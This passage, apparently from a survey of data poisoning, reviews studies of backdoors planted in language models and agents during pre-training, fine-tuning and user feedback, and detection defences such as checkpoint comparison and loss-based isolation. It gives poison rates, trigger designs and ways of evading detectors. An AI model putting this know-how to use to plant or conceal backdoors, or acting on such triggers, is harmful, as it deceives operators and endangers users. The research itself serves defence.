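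Later clean training weakens a backdoor, but slowly. When the researchers poisoned the last of those checkpoints and then finished its pre-training on clean data, the attack's success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps. A displacement in a single direction would shrink exponentially, as in the earlier curvature example. Forgetting would be logarithmic if the backdoor were spread over directions with very different curvatures, because clean training would quickly remove the parts in steep directions and leave the parts in flat ones. That explanation fits the theory of Halder and colleagues, in which old damage fades as a power of training time, but neither group tested it on a backdoor.

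How clean and poisoned batches were mixed also affected how long the backdoor lasted. The backdoor's success rate reached nearly 100% with all three mixtures tested, then fell at different speeds. With one mixture, it fell faster at first than with another but was higher after 3,000 steps, so a measurement taken soon after poisoning is a poor guide to how much of the backdoor will remain.

Forgetting can make a backdoor harder to find. Just after poisoning, Pythia sometimes switched language in response to phrases that only resembled the trigger. Further clean training quickly removed these accidental responses, while the real backdoor faded much more slowly. A tester who tries approximate triggers would therefore be more likely to find recent poison than old poison.

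In fine-tuning, the order of the data mattered more. Poison was most effective when spread evenly through the dataset. When the researchers put it at the beginning, training on 100,000 clean examples afterwards reduced the attack's success to nearly zero. Poison at the end worked well if there were at least 100 poisoned examples and the learning rate stayed constant. When the learning rate fell towards zero, poison at the end did little because the last updates were small.

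Twenty poisoned examples had a lasting effect when they came at the beginning of training, but no effect when they came at the end. Souly and colleagues have no good explanation for why training on the clean data first prevented the model from learning the backdoor, while training on the same data afterwards did not completely remove it.

An operator who controls the order of the training data can use this by fine-tuning on the least trusted data first and finishing with a long run on trusted data. That would be reasonable as one protection among several, but the amount of clean data needed would depend on the backdoor, and the operator would not know which backdoor to test for.

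### What survives post-training

Pre-training poison affects users only if it survives the training that turns a model into an assistant. Zhang, Rando and colleagues pre-trained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then taught each model to imitate good answers (supervised fine-tuning) and to prefer better answers over worse ones (direct preference optimisation). They tried four attacks:

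- a trigger that makes the model write gibberish
- a trigger that makes it repeat private instructions from its prompt
- a trigger that makes it comply with harmful requests
- false or biased comparisons, such as that California is larger than Texas, which need no trigger

Every attack except the one on harmful requests had a measurable effect after post-training, but that doesn't mean all three were reliable. The gibberish attack was the strongest. It worked on up to 100% of prompts and survived at a poison rate of 0.001%, or about a million tokens.

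Souly and colleagues found that backdoors persisted less. When they fine-tuned their poisoned Pythia model to answer German questions in English, as a stand-in for safety training, its language-switching backdoor almost disappeared. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, 50 to 100 such examples weakened the backdoor substantially but did not remove it.

These results are consistent if later training mainly removes behaviour that it contradicts. Safety training includes many refusals of harmful requests, so it directly contradicts the third attack in the list. Training a model to answer German questions in English likewise contradicts a switch into German. Ordinary post-training contains nothing about a random trigger followed by gibberish, so little in it contradicts that backdoor. The experiments were not designed to test this explanation, and differences in model size, dose and training method may also have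 contributed.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, extended the question to agents, which are models that carry out tasks by running commands on a computer. Their backdoor made an agent download and run a program from the attacker's server. They poisoned 0.1% of a 100-billion-token pre-training set, then trained the model further on clean data, using supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning, which rewards the agent for completing tasks.

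One trigger was a rare string that the attacker would have to place where the agent reads it. The other was an ordinary file path containing a company's name, which could turn up in a user's own request. The table shows how often the final agent ran the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts, for the more effective of two kinds of poisoned document:

| Parameters | Ordinary file path | Rare string |
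|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

On ordinary command-line tasks, the poisoned agents never ran the command, and they scored about the same as clean models on capability tests. The attack's success rate was low right after pre-training because the model had not yet learned the format of agent requests. It jumped during supervised fine-tuning on clean data and hardly changed after that. An operator who tested the model only before fine-tuning could therefore conclude that it was safe, and one who saw the jump might wrongly blame the fine-tuning data.

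Documents that stated the false rule in ordinary prose, for example as a note about how a system works, were more effective than those containing sample conversations in which an assistant obeyed the trigger. A filter that checks only for text formatted like a chat would miss the prose documents.

These experiments support the idea that larger models learn more from the same poison, but they don't show whether the absolute amount of poison or its share of the training data matters, because every model trained on 100 billion tokens. The main result comes from a large dose, since 0.1% of the training data is 100 million tokens, about 240 times as many as in the 250 documents of Souly and colleagues. Hu and colleagues also report some successful attacks on the largest model at 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens, which is close to the total in those documents. However, the results at lower rates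 come from single training runs.

### Repeating a false claim

Companies often update a finished model by pre-training it further on newer text, which is called continual pre-training. An attacker can use this stage to target facts the model has already learned. *Layer of Truth* (Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka, 2026) tested this with 52 well-established facts, each paired with a plausible wrong answer, such as Marseille for the capital of France. The researchers further trained models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters only on statements about these facts, and varied the share that were false.

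The researchers recorded how often the models gave the false answer, and also compared the probabilities that each model assigned to the two answers:

log p(true answer) − log p(false answer)

A negative value means the model prefers the false answer. This difference can reveal a weakening preference for the truth before the model's answer changes.

When 10% of the statements were false, the models gave the false answer to 5–9% of questions. At 50% the figure was 27–33%, and at 90% or more it exceeded 55%. The share of unclear answers stayed roughly the same, so the models had mostly replaced one answer with another instead of becoming unsure. The paper's abstract gives a figure of over 55% for poison rates from 50% upwards, but in the detailed results only the two highest poison rates produced it.

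The number of false statements can't be the whole explanation here. When all the statements were false, the models' preferences visibly shifted after about 1,000 training steps. When 10% were false, the models trained for 12,000 steps, equivalent to 1,200 steps of false text, yet few answers changed. The other 90% of the text repeated the correct answers and kept moving the models back towards them. This is the steep case in the displacement formula, where the clean data bears directly on the poisoned behaviour.

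The relevant measure is therefore poison's share of the text about the same subject. Training data contains countless correct statements about the capital of France but may contain only a few dozen about a small company, so a single false claim about the company makes up a much larger share. Extra training data protects a fact only if some of it concerns that fact. The experiment's corpus contained only the tested facts, so its poison percentages should not be read as shares of a normal web collection, where 10% would be enormous.

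Models often kept their preference across several checkpoints and then switched quickly to the false answer. Churina and colleagues concluded that belief did not change smoothly with exposure. However, a gradual change in log-probabilities could also produce a sudden switch, since the preferred answer changes only when the difference in log-probability crosses zero. An operator who checks only whether answers are correct may see no warning before the switch.

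The false preferences were strongest in the last layers of the network. Replacing the internal values at certain layers with those from a clean model restored the correct preference in up to 56.8% of cases. So the poisoned model had not always lost the knowledge it needed to answer correctly, and repairing it may not require teaching it the fact from scratch.

### Poison through user feedback

User ratings can repeat a claim in a similar way, but the model itself writes the text on which it later trains. Hillel and colleagues used about 200 malicious upvotes about an invented animal among 2,000 feedback examples. The similarity to the 250 documents of the pre-training experiments means little, because the experiment didn't test whether 200 votes would also be enough among two million examples.

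Souly and colleagues cite several earlier attacks that poisoned human preference data, including the data for reward models, which score a language model's answers during reinforcement learning. Those studies also didn't vary the mixture of clean and poisoned data to measure how the success rate changes. The fine-tuning results suggest that votes on unrelated subjects would dilute the poison very little, but honest votes on the same claim should dilute it much more.

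Repeated rounds of feedback could compound the effect, because an attacker who can only vote needs the model to produce the replies they want to upvote. If the model makes a false claim in 1% of its replies to a certain prompt, 1,000 attempts yield about ten replies to upvote. If training then raises that rate to 2%, another 1,000 attempts yield about 20.

Suppose, for illustration, that each round of training increases the rate by a fifth. The rate would pass 50% after 22 rounds if growth did not slow. With a new version every five hours, the fastest pace that Cursor describes, that would take less than five days. If downvotes from honest users lowered the rate by as much in each round, it would not grow at all, but on an obscure subject even a small group of attackers could outvote everyone else. The experiment with the invented animal used a single set of feedback, so it doesn't measure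 this growth.

Votes come from accounts, unlike scraped web text, so an operator can add up each account's votes over many rounds, as a server can add up each worker's gradients. If an attacker uses many accounts only a few times each, the operator would have to add up votes by claim instead, which requires recognising the same claim in different wordings.

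## Comparing the current model with an older copy of itself

An operator who can't tell who contributed the data still has the checkpoints saved during training. In their replication of the accumulative attack, Zhu and colleagues tested a defence that relies on one of these checkpoints.

An attacker who poisons a live stream fits each image to the model's parameters at that moment. An alteration that strongly affects the current model may affect a copy from 20 epochs earlier much less, because the parameters have changed since. The two models should therefore differ more on a poisoned image than on a clean one.

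### Memorization Discrepancy

A classifier f with parameters θ turns an image x into a list of probabilities, one for each class. Memorization Discrepancy is the difference between an older checkpoint's output and the current model's output on the same sample:

D(f(x; θ(t−k)), f(x; θ(t)))

Here k is the interval between the two copies, usually in epochs. Zhu and colleagues mostly used the Kullback–Leibler divergence for D. For two lists of probabilities p and q, it is

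D(p, q) = Σ p_i ln(p_i/q_i)

summed over the classes. It is zero if the lists are identical, and it becomes large if a class that is likely under p is very unlikely under q.

This table uses invented probabilities for a photograph of a cat, in the order cat, dog, frog:

| Image | Older checkpoint | Current model | Discrepancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) | (0.85, 0.10, 0.05) | 0.07 |
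| Poisoned | (0.65, 0.25, 0.10) | (0.20, 0.75, 0.05) | 0.56 |

For the clean image, the sum is −0.136 + 0.139 + 0.069 = 0.072. It is positive because further training has made the current model more confident in the right answer. The older copy still classifies the poisoned image as a cat, but the current model classifies it as a dog.

Memorization Discrepancy requires only the image the operator receives. Comparing the current model's outputs on the poisoned image and on the original would be more direct, but the operator never receives the original.

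The Kullback–Leibler divergence depends on the order of the two lists. The paper's definition puts the older checkpoint first, while its algorithm puts the current model first. In the example, swapping them changes the divergence only from 0.56 to 0.55, but the difference can be large when some probabilities are close to zero. An operator should use the same order when setting a threshold and when applying it. Zhu and colleagues saw a similar pattern with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the same in either order.

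### What the theorem leaves open

The paper offers a theorem to explain why the score should work. Let x̂(θ) be the poisoned version of x that an attacker would make for a model with parameters θ, and let S be a clean dataset. The theorem says that in some period of training

D(f(x̂(θ(t)); θ(t)), f(x̂(θ(t−k)); θ(t−k))) − D(f(x; θ(t)), f(x; θ(t−k)))

is proportional to L(S; θ(t−k)) − L(S; θ(t)), the fall in clean loss since the checkpoint. An older checkpoint usually has a higher loss, so it should separate poison from clean data more clearly.

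But the first divergence involves two different poisoned images, one made for each model. A detector runs a single image through both models. The theorem doesn't rule out an alteration that fools both, which would get a low score.

The proof also assumes much of its conclusion. It assumes that poison changes a model's output in proportion to the gap between the model's clean loss and the loss the attacker wants. It then combines divergences as if they were distances along a line, which is not valid for the Kullback–Leibler divergence in general. In a check on CIFAR-10, the predicted relationship held roughly from epoch 5 to epoch 40 but not earlier. The theorem is better read as a plausible explanation than as a guarantee, so support for the score has to come from the experiments.

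### How well the scores separate

Zhu and colleagues measured mean scores on CIFAR-10 for three kinds of network. The table shows two of them, the ResNet and VGG-11, an older design with 11 layers:

| Interval k (epochs) | ResNet, clean | ResNet, poison | VGG-11, clean | VGG-11, poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.43 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| 12 | 0.46 | 1.09 | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| 20 | 0.47 | 1.58 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
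| 28 | 0.73 | 4.02 | 1.98 | 3.65 |
| 36 | 2.46 | 4.10 | 5.70 | 14.54 |

For the ResNet, the poison's mean score was 1.7 times the clean one at an interval of 4 epochs and 5.5 times at 28. At 36 epochs the ratio fell back to 1.7 because the clean score had risen too. A very old checkpoint had learned little, so its outputs differ from the current model's on almost every example.

For VGG-11, clean images scored higher than poisoned ones at five of the six shortest intervals. At those intervals, a detector that flagged high scores would have done worse than one that flagged images at random. For the third network, a small convolutional one, poisoned images had the higher mean score at every interval. An operator would therefore have to test the interval on each new kind of network, and would need some realistic poison to do so.

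An operator can't predict the number of false alarms from the gap between means alone, even when the gap is large. At an interval of 28 epochs, the ResNet's mean score is 0.73 for clean images and 4.02 for poison. If every clean score lay between 0.5 and 1 and every poison score between 3 and 5, a threshold of 2 would separate them perfectly. But if both sets of scores were exponentially distributed with the same means, the threshold that flagged 1% of clean images would be about 3.4, and it would catch only 43% of the poison. At an interval of 4 epochs, the same calculation gives about 7%.

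In the paper's appendix, Zhu and colleagues report that when they ran clean data through their defence, 28% of CIFAR-10 samples and 24% of CIFAR-100 samples exceeded the threshold. These are too many false alarms to identify individual poisoned samples reliably. If 1% of a stream were poisoned and the detector caught all of it, a 28% false-positive rate would mean that fewer than 4% of the flagged samples were poisoned.

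In a separate test on CIFAR-10, 87.5% of poisoned samples went undetected at a high threshold, 37.5% at a medium one and 12.5% at a low one. All three figures are multiples of 12.5%, which suggests the test used few samples.

Clean data could also score highly if it is new to the model. Zhu and colleagues tested this by giving a CIFAR-10 model photographs of house numbers, and found that the scores of poisoned images were more sensitive to the interval. They add that such images are easy to spot by eye, which is true of house numbers among animals and vehicles. Clean images of a subject that the model has learned properly since the checkpoint are a more worrying case. The older copy would get them wrong and the current model would get them right, so they would score highly too.

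### Adversarial training as a defence against poison

Zhu and colleagues correct flagged samples instead of discarding them, because so many are false alarms that discarding them all would waste a lot of good data. Their technique is derived from adversarial training, which was originally meant to protect finished models from adversarial examples. In ordinary adversarial training, the trainer alters each image slightly in whatever way most increases the loss, then trains the model on the altered image.

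Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, explain why it can also protect against poisoned images that still carry correct labels. Suppose the attacker has moved each image by at most ε. The original then lies within ε of the poisoned version, so a model that does well everywhere within ε of the poisoned images must also do well on the originals:

loss on clean data ≤ worst-case loss within ε of the poisoned data

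Six attacks that altered the CIFAR-10 training images reduced accuracy after standard training from 94.6% to between 9% and 61%. Adversarial training kept accuracy between 83% and 87% under the same attacks. On clean training images, however, adversarial training reached only 85.2%, compared with 94.6% for standard training.

The inequality doesn't guarantee that the worst-case loss will be small. Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2023) exploited this in *Is Adversarial Training Really a Silver Bullet for Mitigating Data Poisoning?*, using poison that makes the images less useful however the model trains on them. The poison lowered an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model's accuracy by 13.3%, about as much as discarding 83% of the training data, even though the training allowed for alterations as large as the attacker's.

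Much of the newer work comes from research on "unlearnable examples", images that their owners alter to stop others from training on them. In *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025), adversarial training on such images reached 74.5% accuracy, 21.5% below training on the originals. *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* (Zhu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reports a method that reduced a standard CIFAR-10 classifier to chance accuracy and did more harm than earlier methods under adversarial training.

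Poison can also weaken the protection that adversarial training provides. Tao, Feng and colleagues (2022) show in *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?* that a model adversarially trained on poisoned images with the usual limit ε may be vulnerable to adversarial examples of size ε. They prove that doubling the limit is sufficient, because training then covers everything within 2ε of a poisoned image, including any adversarial example within ε of the clean original. *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (2021) adapts adversarial training to targeted poisoning and backdoors, which the inequality about clean loss doesn't address.

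The 2021 theorem treats the training data as an unordered collection. Tao and colleagues explicitly exclude attackers who exploit the order of the data, as an accumulative attacker does, so adversarial training has no comparable guarantee on a live data stream.

### Correcting suspicious samples

Discrepancy-aware Sample Correction, the defence that Zhu and colleagues built on their score, works as follows:

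1. The trainer keeps one checkpoint from the burn-in phase as a fixed reference. In the main CIFAR tests it came from epoch 20 of 40.
2. For each incoming image, the trainer computes the discrepancy between the current model and the reference.
3. If the score exceeds a threshold P, the trainer changes the pixels slightly to lower the current model's loss on the label supplied, keeping the total change within a fixed limit.
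4. The trainer computes the score again and repeats the correction until the score is no longer above P or the permitted steps run out.
5. The model trains on the batch, with corrected images in place of the ones that arrived.

Adversarial training raises the loss on an image before training on it, but this correction lowers the loss, so the inequality of Tao and colleagues doesn't cover the correction. One of their six attacks makes the same kind of change, using a separate, already trained model to make every training image easier to classify. A network trained on the resulting images reached only 61% accuracy on ordinary images, which is a good reason to correct as few clean images as possible. The correction also relies on the labels being right. If an attacker had labelled a dog as a cat, the trainer would make the image easier to classify as a cat and might reinforce the poison.

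The threshold rises by a fixed amount with each batch m:

P = μ + τm

Zhu and colleagues estimated μ and τ from clean data and used μ = 0.5 and τ = 0.02 for CIFAR-10. The threshold has to rise because the current model keeps moving away from the fixed reference. On clean CIFAR-10 data, the average discrepancy grew from 0.29 in the first batch to 0.81 in the tenth. The threshold for the tenth batch was only 0.70, which helps explain why the defence corrected so many clean images.

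A threshold that keeps rising would eventually stop the defence from working. It reaches 2.5 after 100 batches and 20.5 after 1,000, the length of the accumulative phase in Pang and colleagues' main run. For the difference between the two copies' predictions to exceed 20.5, one copy would have to assign almost all its probability to a class to which the other assigned about one in a billion. In a long stream, the operator would therefore have to recalibrate the threshold from trusted data or replace the older copy with a more recent one.

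### Results under attack and on clean data

The table shows final accuracy after an accumulative phase and a trigger batch, and after 100 clean batches. The models started at 86.3% on CIFAR-10, 94.6% on SVHN and 59.0% on CIFAR-100.

| Data stream | Standard training | Gradient clipping | Adversarial training | Sample correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, attacked | 50.4% | 75.1% | 75.3% | 77.3% |
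| CIFAR-10, clean | 84.4% | 86.2% | 77.2% | 84.7% |
| SVHN, attacked | 70.4% | 88.3% | 88.7% | 88.8% |
| SVHN, clean | 93.4% | 94.5% | 89.9% | 94.7% |
| CIFAR-100, attacked | 32.6% | 43.8% | 44.4% | 45.4% |
| CIFAR-100, clean | 55.8% | 60.2% | 49.5% | 55.0% |

The "adversarial training" in this comparison appears to apply the loss-lowering correction to every image. Under attack, it did almost as well as selective correction, but it did much worse on clean data, so the discrepancy score helped mainly by leaving clean images uncorrected.

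Under attack, sample correction was more accurate than gradient clipping by 2.2 points on CIFAR-10, 0.5 on SVHN and 1.6 on CIFAR-100, though the CIFAR-100 gain is little more than the method's standard deviation of 1.4 points between runs. On clean data, clipping was better by 1.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 5.2 on CIFAR-100, while sample correction was slightly better on SVHN. If every point of accuracy counts equally, sample correction is the better choice only when an operator expects attacks on more than about 40% of streams like the CIFAR-10 one, or 76% of streams like the CIFAR-100 one.

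Sample correction is also slower than clipping. A CIFAR-10 batch took 0.32 seconds with sample correction and 0.025 seconds with clipping, or about 13 times as long. On SVHN, sample correction took less than three times as long.

The attacks in the table differed in length. The attacker sent the trigger batch once the training loss had risen by a set amount, which took one poisoned batch on CIFAR-10 under standard training and three under each defence. The defended models therefore received more poison, but they still ended with higher accuracy.

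After the same number of poisoned CIFAR-10 batches, accuracy was about 77% with each of the starting thresholds 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. With a starting threshold of 0.8, it had already fallen to 66.5% one batch earlier. On clean data, accuracy was more than a percentage point lower with 0.1 than with 0.5. A moderate threshold therefore gave most of the protection with little loss of clean accuracy, at least over the few batches tested.

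In federated learning, the server doesn't receive the images, so it can't correct them. Zhu and colleagues instead used the score to adjust gradient clipping. After 500 poisoned updates, accuracy was 79.8% with this method and 79.0% with ordinary clipping. With clean updates, the two methods were equally accurate.

These experiments didn't test the defence against a well-hidden attack, since the accumulative phase alone lowered the undefended CIFAR-10 model's accuracy by more than ten points. Poison that does less visible harm may also be harder to detect with the score, because the scores of clean and poisoned images were closer together when the alterations were smaller.

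### An attacker who knows about the score

Zhu and colleagues also tested an adaptive attacker who knows which older checkpoint the defender uses. This attacker adds a penalty with weight β to the poisoning objective to keep the discrepancy low.

| Penalty weight β | Accuracy before the trigger batch | Accuracy after it | Single-step drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81.4% | 51.3% | 30.0 points |
| 0.05 | 80.9% | 59.9% | 21.0 points |
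| 0.1 | 80.9% | 69.8% | 11.1 points |
| 0.2 | 80.3% | 74.9% | 5.4 points |

Avoiding a high score made the attack much weaker. This makes sense if the poison exploits features of the current model that the older copy lacks.

But the victim in this test used standard training, without sample correction, so the results don't show which values of β would get past the threshold. If an attacker needed β = 0.2 to evade the defence, the defence would still have protected the model, since its accuracy would end near 75%. If β = 0.05 were enough, an attacker could evade the defence and still lower the model's accuracy by 21 points in one step.

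The same researchers designed both the defence and this attack, and they tried only one way of evading the score. An attacker might instead wait for the threshold to rise, or look for alterations that affect both copies equally. No one seems to have tested such attacks independently yet.

### Choosing a checkpoint to trust

The comparison works only if the older checkpoint predates the poison. If both copies learned from the same poisoned data, they may give the same wrong answer, and the discrepancy will be small. This was not a problem in the experiments, because the older checkpoint came from a burn-in phase on trusted data. A language model trained on web text from the start may have no such phase.

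A reference checkpoint that moves forward during training has the same weakness to slow drift as a rolling baseline. If poison moves the model by a distance v in every update, a checkpoint kept k updates back will differ from the current model by only vk, however long the attack lasts. A fixed checkpoint will differ by vt after t updates, but the difference caused by honest learning also grows.

The choice of trusted checkpoint also matters. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the epoch-20 reference with one from epoch 30 and kept the same threshold, CIFAR-10 accuracy after the attack fell from 77.3% to 63.6%. Recalibrating the threshold raised it to 76.8%. An operator therefore needs to keep some trusted clean data along with the checkpoint to recalibrate the threshold.

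Other work also shows that detection depends heavily on the reference model. *When the World Lies* (2026) planted backdoors in world models, which predict how an environment will respond to actions. Three of four poisoned models fell within the normal range of seven clean ones on every test. The poisoned model's predictions drifted slightly more than the clean baseline's, but this difference could not be used to tell them apart without a matching clean copy.

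*SilentCall* (2026) compares parameters instead of outputs to find backdoors that make an AI agent issue hidden tool calls. It measures the difference with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of two sets of numbers. In both models tested, every block of parameters measured had moved further from the original checkpoint after poisoned fine-tuning than after harmless fine-tuning. To judge how much movement is normal, the defender has to train a harmless version with the same base model and settings, but someone who downloads a finished model may not know those settings.

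*PoTS* (2025) addresses false alarms more directly. An auditor checks a language model's training step by step, starting each check from the preceding checkpoint. The alarm threshold is a quantile of the differences between repeated honest runs. If the threshold is the 99th percentile, roughly 1% of honest steps should set off the alarm. This rate can't be estimated from mean scores like those for the ResNet.

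However, each check in *PoTS* takes the preceding checkpoint as given, so a dishonest trainer who stayed just inside the threshold at every step could still move the model a long way over thousands of steps. The audit is also meant to expose a trainer who tampers with training, not poison already in the agreed data, which the auditor's copy would learn from too.

### Comparing successive updates

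An operator without an old, trusted checkpoint can compare the model's most recent changes with each other. *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* develops this approach for models that learn one task after another. It starts from the idea that a large change may mean either that the new task is poisoned or that a clean task is correcting earlier poison.

A simplified example shows how to tell these cases apart using two successive changes. Suppose a model has one parameter, and each task moves it halfway towards the best value for that task, which is 0 for clean tasks and 8 for poisoned ones. A clean task moves the parameter from 8, where earlier poisoning left it, to 4, and a poisoned task moves it from 0 to 4, so the two changes are equally large.

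Let c(t) be the change made by task t. The gap between the best values of two successive tasks is then

2c(t) − c(t−1)

wherever the parameter started. Two clean tasks that take it from 8 to 4 and then to 2 give 2 × (−2) − (−4) = 0, so there is no alarm. If a clean task leaves it at 0 and a poisoned one moves it to 4, the result is 8. A poisoned task followed by a clean one gives a gap of the same size, so the score can't show which of the two to blame. The actual method, task-to-task verification, does the equivalent for many parameters. When the score is far above its recent average, it discards both updates and returns to the model before them.

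For linear regression in which an attacker alters the labels of K tasks out of T, the paper proves that the expected squared error in the parameters is at most of order

K²/(εT)

where ε is the accepted probability of a false alarm on a pair of clean tasks at any point in the run. Doubling the number of poisoned tasks quadruples this bound, while doubling the total number of tasks halves it. In experiments with image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the method detected all the attacks when 10 of 100 tasks were poisoned. On CIFAR-100, accuracy stayed close to that of a model that nobody had attacked.

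The guarantee covers only a fixed number of poisoned tasks. If an attacker can steadily shift the data in a constant share of the tasks, the paper proves that no method that works by limiting how far each task can move the model can guarantee convergence. Poisoned shifts may then look exactly like honest ones. In the simplified example, an attacker could set each task's best value 0.1 above the previous task's. Each increase would be too small to stand out, but after 80 tasks the best value would have moved from 0 to 8.

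## Samples that are learned too fast or too slowly

Comparing successive updates means judging a whole task or batch at once. A trainer who makes several passes over a fixed dataset can examine individual samples, because training already computes a loss for each one in every epoch. Saving these losses adds almost no overhead. Several defences use them to find backdoor samples, and usually assume that the model learns such samples unusually early.

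### A record for each sample

For a classifier, let p_i(e) be the probability that the model gives to sample i's label in epoch e. The loss on the sample is then −ln p_i(e). *Dataset Cartography* (2020) summarises p_i(e) over the epochs by its mean, called confidence, and its standard deviation, called variability. The trainer can also record when the model first gets a sample right and whether it later gets it wrong again, which is called forgetting.

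The losses in this table are invented. A sample counts as learned once the model gives its label a probability above 50%, which means a loss below 0.69. Confidence and variability are calculated over only the five epochs shown.

| Sample | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 5 | Epoch 10 | Epoch 20 | Confidence | Variability | First learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.6 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.57 | 0.27 | Epoch 5 |
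| Backdoor, simple trigger | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.23 | Epoch 2 |
| Mislabelled | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 0.8 | 0.14 | 0.16 | Not yet |
| Rare but clean | 2.3 | 2.0 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.37 | 0.25 | Epoch 5, forgotten by 10 |

The backdoor sample is easiest to pick out at epoch 2, because by epoch 20 the ordinary sample has a low loss too. The loss on the mislabelled sample rises at first because the model is learning what the image really shows, and it falls only when the model starts to memorise the wrong label.

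At epoch 2, a mislabelled sample and a rare clean one look similar. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) notes that a significant proportion of hard-to-learn samples are mislabelled. Dropping everything the model learns slowly would remove many mislabelled samples, but also the unusual clean samples that the model may most need.

### Why a trigger can be easy to learn

A trigger such as a white square looks the same in every poisoned image and always comes with the same label. The gradients from these images therefore point in much the same direction, and their effects add up quickly. Photographs of cats differ in pose, colour and background, so the model takes longer to learn what they have in common.

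In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) poisoned 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images with each of nine backdoor attacks. For all nine attacks, the average loss fell faster on the poisoned images than on the clean ones, and for six it was almost zero after two epochs. Stronger attacks and higher poison rates made the poisoned images' loss fall even faster. The researchers argue that attackers can't easily avoid this, because a trigger that the model learns slowly would need many more poisoned images to work.

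But deleting the images with the lowest loss at, say, epoch 5 isn't enough, because some poisoned images still have a high loss at that point and some of the attacks work with only 50 or 100 poisoned images. Waiting longer doesn't help, since after about epoch 20 many clean images also have a low loss.

### Anti-Backdoor Learning

The defence that Li and colleagues built on this observation first widens the gap in loss and then makes the model unlearn the backdoor. With their settings it works like this:

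1. For the first 20 of 100 epochs, the trainer minimises sign(ℓ − 0.5) · ℓ instead of the ordinary loss ℓ. Once a sample's loss drops below 0.5, the sign flips and training pushes the loss back up. Most clean samples hover around 0.5, while backdoor samples, whose loss falls much faster, tend to end up below it.
2. At epoch 20, the trainer isolates the 1% of samples with the lowest loss, which is 500 images in CIFAR-10.
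3. For the other 80 epochs, the trainer minimises the loss on the remaining 99% and maximises it on the isolated samples.

If 10% of the data is poisoned, at least 4,500 poisoned images stay in the training set. Unlearning can still work because all the poisoned images share the same link between trigger and label, so raising the loss on 500 of them weakens that link for the rest.

A backdoor's attack success rate is the share of test inputs with the trigger that the model gives the attacker's label. Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, the defence cut the average rate from 97.7% to 7.7%. Accuracy on clean images was 84.8%, slightly higher than without the defence. The attack that best resisted the defence still succeeded 29.8% of the time. Another, which faintly blends a second image into each photograph, succeeded 16.2% of the time. Li and colleagues suspect that the defence didn't fully remove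 this backdoor because clean photographs can contain similar patterns.

The trainer always isolates 1% of the data, even if nobody has poisoned it, so the isolated set is not evidence of an attack. On clean CIFAR-10, these false alarms lowered accuracy only from 89.1% to 88.4%.

Later methods mostly try to select suspected poison more accurately. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) lists several that divide the data adaptively or in stages. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) points out that some clean samples have losses as low as the poison, so no fixed threshold can separate the two. Its method keeps the half of the samples with the lowest loss, raises the loss on the other half, and then splits the kept half again. If 5% of the data is poisoned and no poison is lost, the kept part is 10% poison after one split and 20% after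 two. This produces a strongly backdoored model, which the trainer uses only to identify poison before training a new model on the remaining data.

### Spreading suspicion to similar samples

He, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *SEEP*, use the training record only to find a few very likely suspects in a text dataset. They fine-tune BERT, a small language model, for three epochs and give each sample the score

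mean over epochs of 1/(1 − p)

The 1% of samples with the highest scores become seeds. The method adds each seed's five nearest neighbours, measured by the values in the model's last hidden layer, and then repeatedly adds the neighbours of the new samples. It stops when the newly added samples fall outside regions where the seeds are dense. The trainer then discards the seeds and all the added samples and trains again.

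Extreme certainty raises this score more than early learning does. A sample with probabilities of 0.95, 0.97 and 0.98 scores 34, while one with 0.5, 0.9 and 0.999 has a lower plain average but scores 337, almost all of it from the last epoch. In two tests, the method wrongly flagged 46% and 88% of the clean samples when it used plain averages, compared with 6% and 0.5% when it used the inverse score.

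The next table shows attack success rates on a set of film-review sentences, 20% of them poisoned. One attack inserts a fixed sentence, and the other uses a much subtler trigger, replacing words with synonyms.

| Training | Inserted sentence | Synonyms |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 97.7% |
| Anti-Backdoor Learning | 0.5% | 97.5% |
| Discarding by training record alone | 4.1% | 95.6% |
| SEEP | 2.3% | 29.4% |
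| Clean data only | 2.4% | 22.4% |

Even a clean model misclassifies some sentences with swapped words, as the bottom row shows, so 29.4% is only 7 points above the best an operator could hope for. The training record was enough to stop the inserted-sentence attack but barely reduced the success of the synonym attack, where most of the reduction came from the search for neighbours. SEEP also cut the synonym attack's success rate from about 98% to 17–18% in classifiers built on Llama 2 and Mistral, two models with 7 billion parameters. It did less well on a set of offensive tweets, where the same attack still succeeded 77% of the time.

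False alarms would become a problem at lower poison rates. On a set of news articles, SEEP missed 0.3% of the poison on average but flagged 13.4% of the clean articles. With 20% poison, about 65% of the flagged articles would be poisoned. That share would fall to about 7% with 1% poison if the error rates stayed the same.

The size of the seed set is a harder limit. SEEP still worked when 1% of samples were poisoned, the lowest rate He and colleagues tested. At a rate of 0.1%, however, at least nine tenths of the seeds would be clean, so the search would spread mostly from clean samples. A few hundred poisoned documents in a large training set make up far less than 0.1% of it.

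### Poison that the model learns late

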